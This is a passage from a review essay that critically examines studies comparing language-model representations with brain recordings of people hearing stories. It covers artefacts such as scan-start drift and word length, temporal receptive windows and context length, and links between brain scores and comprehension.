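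A language model's representations are also unusual at the start of a story, because little text has come before. A model with only 64 tokens of context must be at the 64th token of the story. A regression can use this difference as a measure of elapsed time and predict the drift from it.

Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens, which takes about two minutes at three words a second. While the context grows, its length tracks elapsed time. With a limit of 20 tokens, it would stop growing after a few seconds. The longer context could therefore predict brain activity better because it tracks time for longer, which would make it look as if the brain uses a long stretch of earlier text even if it doesn't.

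The researchers found that the drift could inflate measured performance by up to 20%. The effect was mostly in areas that process the sounds of speech, such as early auditory cortex, and was stronger for a model's early layers than its later ones. It therefore can't explain most of the high scores in regions that respond to meaning. To correct for it, they left out the first 100 seconds of each test story.

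People heard *The Little Prince* in nine separate runs, so leaving out 100 seconds from each would discard 15 minutes, or about 15% of the recording. Keeping the earlier chapters in the model's prompt would prevent its context from restarting with each run, but the drift would still add noise.

### Word length and auditory cortex

Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Toneva explains that longer written words usually have more sounds when spoken, so the regression can use the model's information about the number of letters to predict how auditory cortex responds to those sounds. Her group located the word-length information in one text model and disrupted it, and the model could then no longer predict auditory cortex activity.

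This is better evidence than adding word length to the regression would be, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. But they suspected that the correlation was misleading only because scientists already know a lot about auditory cortex. Toneva warns that similar correlations could mislead researchers in regions they understand less well.

The same problem may affect recent work on whole stories. In a study of *The Little Prince*, Yang and colleagues found the highest brain scores in primary auditory cortex, even though their main model, BERT, was trained only on text. They held out complete runs for testing, so leakage between neighbouring scans can't be the reason. Word length or word rate seems a more likely explanation than comprehension.

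Researchers can make many other such mistakes with audiobooks. A narrator might speak louder when Hanna calls Paul a coward in front of the village. A model that represents the scene as a quarrel could then predict activity in a region that responds only to loudness. A researcher who didn't measure loudness might conclude that the region responds to conflicts between characters.

### Larger models and longer lists of numbers

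Larger language models often predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that performance rose by about 15% between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 30 billion. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) also found that brain alignment increased with model size. Larger models may score higher because they represent language better, but they also represent each word with more numbers, which gives the regression more variables to predict from.

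An untrained network can help predict brain activity because its features, though random, still depend on the text. The network mixes information about each word and its position in thousands of arbitrary ways. With enough mixtures, a regression has a good chance of finding some that track whatever a voxel responds to, such as word length.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia models on three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. In four of the five sets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller ones at every depth tested. The improvement from training shrank as the models grew, significantly so in 14 of 20 comparisons. In three of the sets, including both fMRI sets, it fell to zero for models with more than a few billion parameters.

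Lin and colleagues suggest that language models and human sentence processing may be substantially mismatched, and that the mismatch grows with model size. This claim goes further than their results. A trained and an untrained model could get the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's activity, the trained model from word meaning and the untrained one from word length. Subtracting one score from the other can't reveal this difference, but fitting both models in one regression could.

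Their fMRI tests also had weaknesses. For the recordings of people reading passages, they followed the 2021 study's procedure, which used shuffled splits. For the story recordings, they cut the data into 30-second chunks and split these between the training and test sets, so moments near the edges of a chunk still had close neighbours in the other set. This leakage may favour untrained models, which can also represent nearby moments similarly.

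More numbers can even make predictions worse. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 scans per person to fit each regression. Their model with 66 billion parameters produced lists of 9,216 numbers, and the regression used four delayed copies of each list, so it needed 36,864 weights per voxel, more than there were scans. Performance stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters, and the researchers think this was the reason.

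Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends brain scores against concerns about the number of dimensions. He compared 19 language models with brain recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. The main results held after he compressed each person's brain activity from about 200,000 numbers to 50. But this compression reduces the number of values the regression has to predict, so it doesn't address Lin and colleagues' concern, which is about how many numbers the regression can use to predict them.

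Parra also tested three models trained on proteins instead of language and found no alignment with the brain. This shows that a large trained network does not necessarily align with the brain, but a protein model is a weak comparison because its training gave it no way to process English words. Models trained on computer code are a fairer comparison. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared 20 code models with five models trained on simple children's stories, and attributes brain alignment to training on natural language.

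Another of Parra's results supports the critics. When he removed word-order information from the models, their brain scores fell by up to 0.4. He takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters. But sentence length can also be inferred from word-order information, and length predicted brain activity well in these recordings.

### Evidence that meaning contributes

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, offer a more positive explanation of brain scores. A model's middle layers usually predict brain activity best, although its last layer is best at predicting the next word. Cheng et al. suggest that the middle layers do well because they contain the richest abstract information about what the words mean.

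They measured this richness by intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a layer's representations vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, a layer with thousands of numbers per word might vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

One study tested six language models and three speech models on fMRI recordings of three people and ECoG recordings of nine. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension were usually the best at predicting brain activity. Once intrinsic dimension was taken into account, a layer's ability to predict the next word did not help explain its fMRI scores. It still helped explain the ECoG scores, but its effect was about a quarter as large.

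Cheng and colleagues also tested whether high dimension is enough to produce a match. They gave every word a random list of numbers and expanded these lists to raise their intrinsic dimension. The correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04, while trained-model layers with a lower intrinsic dimension exceeded 0.1. They concluded that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language and doesn't cause the match.

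This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently long list of numbers will produce a high brain score. It doesn't settle the dispute with Lin and colleagues, because their untrained transformers had lists of up to 5,120 numbers and mixed in information from the surrounding words, while the random lists here had at most 2,048 numbers and carried no information about context.

Cheng and colleagues' result also doesn't show that models follow stories, because they measured the models' intrinsic dimension on unrelated pieces of text of 20 words each. A layer could represent the meaning of 20 words very well and still contain no information about who cracked the hull of Paul's boat.

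Kolling and Toneva's comparison of LLaMA2-7B with 65 scores for each word's meaning supports the same conclusion. Those scores could account for 71% of the brain activity that LLaMA2-7B explained. They also compared the ten most concrete properties, such as "face", "body" and "music", with the ten most abstract, such as "cognition" and "consequential". The concrete properties shared more explained variance with LLaMA2-7B across the whole brain and in three of four language regions. In a detective story, whether an event is consequential probably matters more than whether it involves a face.

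Some of the 71% may not reflect meaning. Kolling and Toneva added up the scores of all the words in each scan, so scans with more words tended to have higher totals. They point out that this makes the properties correlate with one another, and show that the correlations keep nearly the same pattern after removing the effect of word rate. But their comparison of the scores with LLaMA2-7B doesn't separate word rate from meaning, so both the scores and the model could be predicting the brain's response to faster speech.

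Yang and colleagues' study of *The Little Prince* provides the best evidence that the match isn't limited to one language. Models predicted activity in many of the same regions for English, Mandarin and French listeners, including parts of the default mode network, though the scores in that network were low, averaging at most 0.038. The overlap is still hard to attribute to English spelling or one narrator's voice, but word rate could contribute to it in all three languages.

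In all three languages, a model that represents each word with a fixed list of numbers predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account. Comparing two layers of BERT showed more benefit from context. The last layer explained activity that the context-free input layer didn't in 46 of 416 regions, while the input layer had no such advantage in any region.

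But Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while their listeners knew everything that had happened to the little prince so far. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model with the whole story in its prompt would do better. Yang and colleagues also note that the book has simple grammar and a largely linear plot, so individual words may predict brain activity better than they would in a more complicated story.

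Together, these studies make it likely that some of the activity that models predict reflects the meaning of words and sentences. This is a large part of step 2, but the part that matters most for long stories is the listener's understanding of what came before. None of the studies separates that understanding from the meaning of the current sentence.

### Whether the right model would win

Suppose a study avoids all these traps and finds that model A predicts brain activity slightly better than model B. Concluding that A represents the story more as the brain does assumes that the more brain-like model will usually get the higher score. Researchers can test this assumption by simulation.

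Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for vision. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments about as variable as real people's, fitted all 20 models to those judgments, and checked whether the model that had generated them ranked first.

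The correct model was one of 20 candidates, so guessing would have picked it 5% of the time. With more data, the correct model fit best more often, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of simulated judgments. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the flexible fitting step, which can change which objects a model represents as similar.

The study was about images and behaviour, so its figures don't apply to stories and brain recordings. But encoding models use the same kind of flexible fitting, and story recordings usually provide only thousands of scans per person. Comparing language models with real brains is also harder than the simulation, because none of the candidate models is a brain.

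Stricter comparisons may help to distinguish models with equal scores. In another vision study, *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the pattern of similarities and differences between brain regions, as well as predicting each region separately. Models that seemed equivalent in a single region differed sharply in how well they reproduced this pattern. The researchers argue that ordinary scores may be enough to choose a useful predictor, but that claims about shared computations need stronger evidence.

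### Checks for a study of a long story

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists several controls that would suit long narratives. With those and the lessons above, a study that claims a model follows a book as readers do should pass at least these checks:

- Hold out whole chapters, and preferably test on a different book. Chapters of the same novel share characters, so a regression could learn how a voxel responds to the name "Poirot" without learning anything about the plot.
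- Leave out the first 100 seconds of every scan.
- Include loudness, word rate, word length and position in the regression, and report what the model adds to them. Give the result with and without position, since the plot also develops as the book goes on.
- Fit the trained model together with an untrained version of the same size.
- Compare the full model with one that gets only the current sentence, and with one that gets the earlier text in shuffled blocks. If shuffling the earlier chapters makes no difference, the score doesn't depend on the order of events.
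- Shift the brain recording in time so that it no longer matches the text. Any score that remains comes from slow trends.
- Generate artificial recordings from one of the candidate models, with realistic noise, and check that the analysis picks that model.

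## How much earlier text shapes the brain's response

Brain activity during a sentence may depend on that sentence alone, or also on what the listener heard a minute or a week before. A brain score is evidence about following a story only if earlier text affects brain activity, so researchers have tried to measure how far back the effect extends. Some shuffle the story that people hear, while others play it in order and limit how much of it the language model receives.

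### Shuffled stories

A brain region's temporal receptive window is the length of preceding input that affects its response. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), Hasson, Yang and colleagues tried to measure these windows by showing silent films forwards, backwards, or in pieces in the wrong order. Some regions responded in a repeatable way only when the film ran normally. The researchers estimated that the precuneus, on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the back, depended on about 12 seconds of film, and that the temporo-parietal junction, behind and above the ear, depended on about 36 seconds.

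Three years later, Lerner, Honey and colleagues applied the idea to speech in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*. They cut a seven-minute recording of "Pieman" into 608 pieces of a word or two, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs, and shuffled the pieces. They also played the story intact and backwards. For each version, they measured the inter-subject correlation among 11 listeners.

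People who hear the same shuffled version still hear the same sounds in the same order. A region that responds only to the sound of the moment should therefore behave alike in all of them. A region that needs half a minute of coherent story has nothing coherent to work with, so its activity should differ from one listener to the next. The results followed this pattern:

| Most disrupted version with a reliable response | Average length of a piece | Regions |
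|---|---|---|
| Story played backwards | none | early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled words | 0.7 seconds | areas next to early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.7 seconds | areas further along the temporal lobe |
| Shuffled paragraphs | 38 seconds | temporo-parietal junction, precuneus |
| Intact story | 7 minutes | medial prefrontal cortex |

When the words were out of order, activity in the regions at the bottom of the table fluctuated as strongly as during the intact story, but it was no longer synchronized across listeners.

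Lerner and colleagues then cut up the brain responses recorded during the shuffled paragraphs, rearranged the pieces to follow the original story, and correlated the result with the responses to the intact story. The two matched in the precuneus, so its response to a paragraph was similar whatever came before it. They did not match in the medial prefrontal cortex, which suggests that its response to a paragraph depends on the earlier paragraphs.

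The experiment sets only loose limits on each window. The precuneus needed somewhere between 8 and about 38 seconds of coherent speech, a range that includes the 12 seconds estimated from silent films. The medial prefrontal cortex needed more than a paragraph, but a seven-minute story can't show whether its window is two minutes or two hours. Lerner and colleagues also doubt that windows have a fixed length in seconds, since people can still understand a sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed. They expect windows to depend more on the amount of information.

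Shuffling also makes a story tedious. Listeners who can't follow it may think about other things, and their brain responses would then diverge even in a region with a short window. This can't easily explain the whole gradient, because early auditory cortex kept responding reliably, but it could exaggerate the differences among higher regions.

### A dispute about the language network

On Lerner's map, windows appear to lengthen within the language network, from single words in parts of the temporal lobe to sentences and paragraphs in parts of the frontal lobe. Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, disputed this. They pointed out that Lerner and colleagues had compared the same coordinates in different people's brains, although a spot in one person's language network may belong to another network in someone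 else. They also argued that two regions may hardly differ even if one responds significantly to shuffled words and the other narrowly misses significance.

Blank and Fedorenko therefore located seven language regions separately in each of 19 people by finding where activity was higher for sentences than for lists of made-up words. The same people listened to the five versions of "Pieman". On the whole, the regions tracked shuffled sentences and paragraphs as reliably as the intact story. They tracked shuffled words less well, and the backwards recording weakly or not at all.

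The seven regions did differ significantly in how much shuffling affected them (p = 0.014), but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.16) when Blank and Fedorenko left out the middle frontal gyrus, which had a somewhat longer window. When they compared only shuffled sentences with shuffled words, the difference among the remaining six regions was close to significant (p = 0.057). They describe their result as a lack of evidence for differences, which is weaker than evidence that the regions are the same. However, the experiment could detect differences, since nearby voxels that responded less selectively to language did have different windows.

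A later study with Fedorenko as senior author did find differences. MIT News' *Scientists find neurons process language on different timescales* reports that the language network contains groups of neurons with shorter and longer windows. Fedorenko explained that these groups are interleaved, so fMRI can't separate them. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, which used recordings from electrodes in the brain, deeper layers of a language model best matched later activity in three language areas, but an area near early auditory cortex had no such ordering. That result concerns the delay before a response, not how much earlier text affects it.

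Longer stretches of earlier text still affect some regions outside the language network. Blank and Fedorenko compared the language network's regions with two in the default mode network, and found that shuffling sentences or paragraphs disrupted the default mode regions more. Whether the default mode network builds situation models is less clear. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) cites evidence that it consists of two parallel networks, one of which people use to think about other people's thoughts. The paper recommends revisiting the early findings and suggests that several specialised systems might work together to produce a situation model.

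If the language network responds to shuffled sentences as reliably as to a story, a model could get a very high brain score without following the plot.

### Limiting what the model receives

Researchers can also play listeners the intact story and shuffle only the model's input. *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language* (2021) reproduced most of Lerner's map this way, although some frontal regions also seemed to respond to single words. The method works with any ordinary story, so the researchers could extend it to 305 people and fifteen stories.

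*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes how researchers fitted an encoding model to ordinary stories, then used it to predict brain responses to 100 scrambled versions of a new story, too many for a volunteer to listen to. But a model fitted only to coherent stories can't have learned how the brain responds when a listener is confused or bored, so its predictions for scrambled text need checking against real listeners.

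A simpler method is to limit the model's context. For example, researchers give the model only the 5 words before each word and calculate the brain score, then repeat this with 15 and 45 words. If a voxel's score rises between 5 and 15 words and then stays level, the text between 5 and 15 words back probably helps predict its activity.

In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) used those three lengths with brain recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on novels cut to each length, whereas earlier researchers had mostly shortened the input to a model that was already trained. The model with 5 tokens of context had therefore learned to use those tokens as well as it could. For a comparison with no context, they used GloVe, which gives each word a fixed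 list of numbers.

In a 2023 study using GPT-2, the left hemisphere was more sensitive to short contexts and the right hemisphere to long ones, where "long" means 45 tokens, or about 17 seconds of the audiobook. GPT-2 was already an old model at the time, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but training a separate model for each context length is still good practice.

Early layers of language models tend to match early brain responses, and deep layers tend to match later ones. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 models and found that this ordering depended on both context length and model size.

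A score that rises with more context is more informative than one that stays flat. If more context improves the score, and the researchers have ruled out artefacts such as the drift at the start of a scan, earlier text probably affects the brain's response. If more context doesn't help, the brain may have stopped depending on the earlier text, or the features used in the regression may not contain the relevant part of it.

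The second possibility is plausible because a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens at any later point. When it processes "Paul turned back", it doesn't have to copy the information about Marta's putty into the list for the word "back". If it doesn't, an encoding model that uses only the list for the current word will miss the putty, even though the language model still has access to it.

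### A model with a running summary

*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (January 2025) tested whether supplying earlier text to a language model in a different way would improve predictions of brain activity. The researchers used fMRI recordings of 219 people listening to spoken stories. They first varied the model's context window and found that the model predicted brain activity effectively only when the window was short, up to a few dozen words.

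They then built what they call an incremental-context model. It combines the latest stretch of text with a summary of everything before it, and updates the summary as the story goes on. In outline, if $c_t$ is the latest stretch and $m_t$ the summary, then

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, c_{t-1})$$

and the representation used to predict the brain depends on $m_t$ and $c_t$ together. The function $f$ stands for whatever writes the new summary from the old one and the text that has just gone by.

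Here is what three kinds of model might have available at the moment Paul turns back:

| Model | What it has from earlier in the story |
|---|---|
| Short window | The putty gave way and the boat began to fill with water. |
| Long window | Every word since Marta took the boat, including the bread. |
| Short window and summary | The same sentence about the putty, plus "Marta secretly patched Paul's boat. Viktor is ill, and Paul has gone for the doctor." |

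The model with a summary predicted activity significantly better than the others in higher-order regions, which integrate information over long periods. The researchers conclude that the brain adds to its understanding of a story a little at a time, whereas a language model processes a large window of text all at once.

This fits Kauf and colleagues' point that people, unlike models, soon forget the exact wording of earlier text. But the better prediction could have other explanations.

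The summary gives the regression information that a short window lacks, and almost any such information might help. Even a list of the characters who have appeared so far would distinguish the second half of a story from the first. A summary also changes slowly, as does activity in regions with long windows, so it can predict that activity partly because both drift over several minutes, regardless of its content. The gain appeared in higher-order regions, which is evidence against the idea that any extra numbers would improve the prediction, since those should help elsewhere too. But slowness could still explain some of the gain, because its effect would appear in the same regions.

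A convincing control would change only the summary's content. Researchers could give the model a summary of a different story, of the same length and updated at the same moments. They could also change one important fact in a correct summary, such as who damaged the boat. If the model predicted brain responses as well with the false summary as with the true one, the gain would have little to do with following the plot. A third control would replace the summary with the same number of words copied from the earlier text, to test whether summarising matters or any reminder is enough.

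The conclusion about language models is also a little too strong. The result shows that a long-window model's representations don't predict brain responses well under this method. As the putty example shows, the model may still have the earlier events available in a part the regression doesn't use. Asking the model to write a summary would bring those events into the part the regression uses.

### Conversations and films

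In two more recent studies, longer contexts helped, at least up to a point. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, scanned eight Japanese speakers for roughly three hours each while they talked with an experimenter about 27 topics. They processed the transcripts with a GPT model, using between 1 and 32 seconds of context. Averaged across the cortex, predictions of brain activity improved as the context grew and then got worse. The regression had the same number of features at every context length, so its size can't explain this pattern.

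Features of the participant's own speech best explained the brain's response when they covered 1 to 4 seconds of context, and features of the experimenter's speech did so at 16 to 32 seconds. This may be because a speaker already knows what the conversation is about and mainly has to plan the next few words, while a listener has to work out how each remark relates to earlier ones.

For that analysis, the model processed each person's words separately. When Yamashita and colleagues gave it a single transcript of both people, its predictions were slightly less accurate overall, and context length made no significant difference. This is puzzling because the full transcript is closer to what the participants had followed. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that the model was less able to use the longer context when the two people's words were combined.

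In *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from four people watching feature films. They fitted encoding models on two films and tested them on a third, *Life*. They gave each video model clips of 3 to 24 seconds. Two of these models processed video and sound together, and two processed only the pictures.

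With longer clips, the normalised scores of the two models with sound rose from 0.67 to 0.943 for Qwen-2.5-Omni and from 0.67 to 0.894 for DATE. The picture-only models barely improved, from 0.58 to 0.621. Longer clips helped most in higher-order regions such as the posterior cingulate cortex, while clips of 3 to 6 seconds were best for visual areas and an early language area.

The score of 0.943 is normalised, meaning that Oota and colleagues divided each correlation by how well the other three viewers' recordings predicted the same voxel. If those recordings reached a correlation of 0.20 and the model reached 0.19, the normalised score would be 0.95, even though most of the voxel's activity would still be unexplained.

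Overlap between the clips may account for part of the rise. A new clip began every 1.49 seconds, so neighbouring 24-second clips shared about 94% of their content, while neighbouring 3-second clips shared half. Longer clips therefore give smoother features, which may suit slow brain regions. But the picture-only models used the same overlapping clips and gained very little, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the rise.

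The models with sound, unlike the picture-only models, also received an instruction, such as to summarise the story or explain a character's motives. Oota and colleagues found that the instruction contributed more than the sound for longer clips. The advantage of the models with sound therefore comes from several differences between the two groups of models.

| | Spoken stories | Conversations | Films |
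|---|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 8 | 4 |
| What the model received | text | transcribed speech | video, with or without sound |
| What the numbers represented | recent text, with or without a summary | the words in each second, given earlier talk | a whole clip |
| Best context | up to a few dozen words | 16–32 seconds for listening | 24 seconds, the longest tested |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A few dozen words take perhaps 10 to 20 seconds to say, so the best context length in all three studies was somewhere between 10 and 30 seconds. The film study may not have tested contexts long enough for its scores to fall.

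The two studies also differ in how earlier material enters the regression. In the film study, the regression used an average over the model's response to the entire clip, often while the model was summarising it. In the conversation study, it used the words of the current second, which the earlier talk could influence only indirectly. Perhaps longer contexts help when researchers put the earlier content directly into the features, as they also do with the running summary. Testing this would require using both kinds of representation on the same recordings, because the studies differ in many other ways.

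### Slow drift and sudden shifts

Someone following a story has to accumulate information gradually but also adjust quickly when the scene changes. In *Coherence in the brain unfolds across separable temporal regimes*, Staub, Rabe and colleagues (2025) looked for these two processes in one healthy adult, who listened to thirteen crime stories, more than seven hours of audio, in a scanner with a very strong 7-tesla magnet.

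Staub and colleagues used a language model to calculate two signals from the text. Drift follows the gradual change in context, and shift marks abrupt changes between events. Readers did not have to mark event boundaries by hand, as they do in the segmentation experiments. The researchers fitted an encoding model with these signals and tested it on stories they had left out.

Drift predicted activity in the main regions of the default mode network. Shift predicted activity on both sides of the brain, in primary auditory cortex and language areas. The signal that best fit activity in default mode and parietal regions was one in which meaning accumulates and gradually fades.

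The drift result agrees well with Lerner's map, but the shift result in primary auditory cortex does not. In the scrambling experiments, early auditory cortex responded to the current sound regardless of the order of events. The shift result more likely arises because narrators pause or change their tone at the start of a new scene, and auditory cortex responds to the pause. Adding pause length to the regression would help settle this.

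With a single participant, we also can't tell how typical the pattern is.

A memory that fades steadily has an obvious limitation in a detective story. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each new sentence $x_t$ updates the accumulated meaning $a_t$ like this:

$$a_t = 0.9\,a_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

If a sentence's influence shrinks by 10% with each new sentence, a sentence from 20 sentences ago has $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the influence of the current one. After 100 sentences, it has 0.003%. Such a signal could represent the general topic and mood of the last few minutes, but in a detective novel it would lose a clue from the second chapter long before the detective explained it. A reader who recognises the clue during the explanation must have stored it in some other way.

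### Predicting what comes later

Lerner and colleagues suggested that a brain region that takes in a long stretch of the past might also predict further into the future. They reasoned that the beginning of a sentence helps a listener predict its end, and the story so far helps them predict what the next sentences will be about.

A listener may use something heard ten minutes ago to predict the next word, or may use the current sentence to predict something that will happen ten minutes later. These are separate claims that need separate evidence.

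*Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales* supports a version of the first. It calculated how surprising speech is given two kinds of context, one that changes continuously and one made up of events that become coarser at longer timescales. Surprisal from the continuous context was related to activity in temporal and parietal areas only at short timescales. Surprisal from the event-based context was related to how areas with neighbouring timescales influenced one another, all along the hierarchy. The paper argues that storing the past as increasingly coarse events is an efficient way to make predictions. This resembles the running summary, and again supports a compressed record of the past over a word-for-word one.

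The second claim is harder to test. Researchers could give an encoding model representations of words the listener hasn't heard yet. If these representations improve the model's predictions of current brain activity, the listener may have been anticipating those words.

But the improvement could also come from the text itself. Nearby words in a story usually concern the same things, so upcoming words contain information about the present scene. When Paul sets off for the mainland, the next sentence is likely to mention a boat or water. A listener thinking only about Paul at sea would have brain activity related to those words, even without predicting them. If the features of the current text describe the scene imperfectly, features of later text can supply the missing information. The slow blood response makes it even harder to distinguish this effect from prediction.

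A better test would use a point in the story where two continuations fit equally well, and lead different listeners to expect different ones. For example, researchers could tell half the listeners beforehand that Paul will reach the doctor and the other half that he'll turn back, then play everyone the same sentences about his departure. If a region's activity reflected what each group expected, the shared text couldn't explain the difference between the groups. Although the researchers would have supplied the expectations, this test would separate what listeners expect from what happens next in the text.

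### From half a minute to a whole novel

A novel of 72,700 words, the average length in Pink and colleagues' set of books, takes about eight hours to read aloud. The stretches of text in these experiments are tiny by comparison:

| Stretch | Length | Share of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Longest context in Pasquiou and colleagues | about 17 seconds | 0.06% |
| Longest film clip in Oota and colleagues | 24 seconds | 0.08% |
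| Longest context in Yamashita and colleagues | 32 seconds | 0.1% |
| Average paragraph of "Pieman" | 38 seconds | 0.1% |
| All of "Pieman" | 7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Average crime story in Staub and colleagues | a little over half an hour | about 7% |

The last two rows overstate the evidence, because participants can hear a half-hour story without researchers measuring how its opening affects their brain responses at the end. The feature films have the same problem. At the end of *Life*, viewers could remember its opening, but the model never had more than 24 seconds of the film.

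The idea of a window may not apply to a whole book, because it implies that only text within a certain distance affects the response. In a novel, a remark from five hours ago may still matter a great deal when the conversation that followed it no longer does. The reader probably retrieves the remark from memory when something prompts it, so its influence could disappear for two hundred pages and then return.

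To detect the effect of early text on later brain responses, researchers would have to change something early in a book and measure the response much later. They could prepare two versions of a detective novel that differ only in an early scene, such as whether the doctor is seen near the study. Two groups would read different versions at home over a week, then listen to the same late chapter in a brain scanner. Any consistent difference between the groups during that chapter would have to come from the earlier scene. Researchers could then give a language model each version and check whether its representations of the late chapter differed at the same moments as the groups' brain responses.

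Existing recordings allow only a weak version of this comparison. In the Sherlock Holmes data from Mantegna and colleagues, one person heard *A Study in Scarlet* from the beginning, and 32 others heard only chapters 11 and 12. If that person's responses to those chapters differed from the others', the earlier chapters might be the reason, but so might any other difference between that person and the rest. With 30 people in each group and one hour of scanning per person, the two-version experiment would need 60 hours of scanner time, less than the one listener spent on the nine Sherlock Holmes books.

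## Whether brain alignment and understanding go together

BrainAlign rests on the hope that a language model whose representations are closer to brain activity will also understand long stories better. Even an artefact-free brain score can't establish this, because the model may not use what it shares with the brain. Researchers have looked for a connection by comparing listeners who understood a story with listeners who didn't, and by training models on tasks that seem to need understanding. They have also altered models' representations to bring them closer to brain recordings or move them further away. Only these last experiments change brain alignment directly, so they come closest to testing the claim.

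### Listeners who understood more

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022), in *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity*, tested whether GPT-2 matches people's brain activity better when they have understood the story. They used fMRI recordings from the Narratives collection of 101 people listening to seven stories, which lasted 4 to 19 minutes each and 70 minutes in total. Most people heard only some of the stories, which gave 237 pairs of listener and story. A questionnaire after each story scored the listener's comprehension from 0 to 1. For each pair, the researchers fitted an encoding model and averaged its brain score over all voxels.

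Brain scores and comprehension scores had a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was above 0.40 within every story and reached 0.76 in one, so it didn't arise just because some stories were easier for both people and GPT-2. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for a quarter of the variation in comprehension ($0.50^2 = 0.25$), which leaves three quarters unexplained, not half as Caucheteux and colleagues write.

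The regions with the highest brain scores were not always those most closely linked to comprehension. Auditory cortex had high brain scores, but they were only weakly related to how well a person had understood. Brain scores in the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, were modest but strongly related to comprehension. A ranking of models by average brain score may therefore depend mostly on voxels that matter little for following a story.

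The link with comprehension also grew stronger when GPT-2 could use more of the earlier text, and it was still growing between about 300 and 1,000 words of context. This is some of the better evidence that a model's longer context can capture something about comprehension.

But differences in attention could produce much of the correlation. Suppose that all listeners understand whatever they attend to equally well, and that GPT-2 predicts their brain activity with a correlation of 0.10 while they attend and not at all while their minds wander. Suppose also that they guess among four options when a question concerns a part they missed:

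| Share of the story the listener attends to | Brain score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 63% |

Brain scores and comprehension scores correlate perfectly here, even though the listeners differ only in how much they listened. A restless listener may also move more in the scanner, which makes the recording noisier.

Caucheteux and colleagues tested a related explanation by predicting brain activity from speech sounds and word rate. These brain scores correlated only weakly with comprehension (0.17). This is limited evidence against attention as an explanation, because a listener whose mind has wandered may still respond normally to the sounds. In the scrambling experiment by Lerner and colleagues, early auditory cortex responded reliably even to a story played backwards. Supplementary analyses by Caucheteux and colleagues suggested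 that attention explains part of the link but not all of it. They acknowledge that they did not control attention, prior knowledge or working memory.

A useful control would be each listener's inter-subject correlation, which can be calculated without a language model. Researchers could check whether GPT-2's brain score still predicts comprehension after accounting for this correlation. If it didn't, the brain score would only be an indirect measure of whether someone is following the story.

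The result can't show that a more brain-like model understands more, because the same GPT-2 processed the story for every listener and only the listeners varied. GPT-2 was poor at answering questions and summarising, yet its representations helped distinguish attentive, well-informed listeners from confused ones.

### A null result and a reversed one

Later work has not replicated the link with comprehension. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the next sentence (not word) in large language models*, analysed fMRI recordings of 50 people reading 31 sentences about sending humans to Mars. People who read faster had brain activity more similar to the models' representations, but people with more accurate comprehension did not. Fifty people would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.50 in a single test. However, Caucheteux and colleagues deliberately chose stories on which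 comprehension scores varied a lot, whereas the Mars text was the easiest in its collection. It was also explanatory, with no plot to follow.

*Contextual Language Representations Link Narrative Processing to Language and Literacy in Children* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found links in the opposite direction. The researchers scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children while they listened to a four-minute story, and predicted their brain activity from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. Sixteen of the children had taken a full set of literacy, language and intelligence tests, and seven of those 16 had a diagnosed learning disorder.

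Children who were better at writing dictated characters had lower brain scores in a region of the left frontal lobe and insula (rank correlation −0.85). Children with better overall literacy had lower scores in a left visual region (rank correlation −0.82).

These were the only significant results among 5,104 tests. The researchers corrected for multiple testing separately within 22 sets of 232 regions, allowing a 5% error rate in each. If there were no real links, we would still expect about one set to produce a false result (22 × 0.05 = 1.1), so two is not much more than we would expect by chance.

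The brain score in this study was also unusual because He and colleagues fitted each regression to the other 22 children's responses and tested it on the remaining child's response to the same story. With 1,536 features for 324 moments in time, the regression could reproduce much of the children's shared response whatever the features represented, although the penalty on large weights limited this. A low score may mean only that a child's brain responded differently from the other children's.

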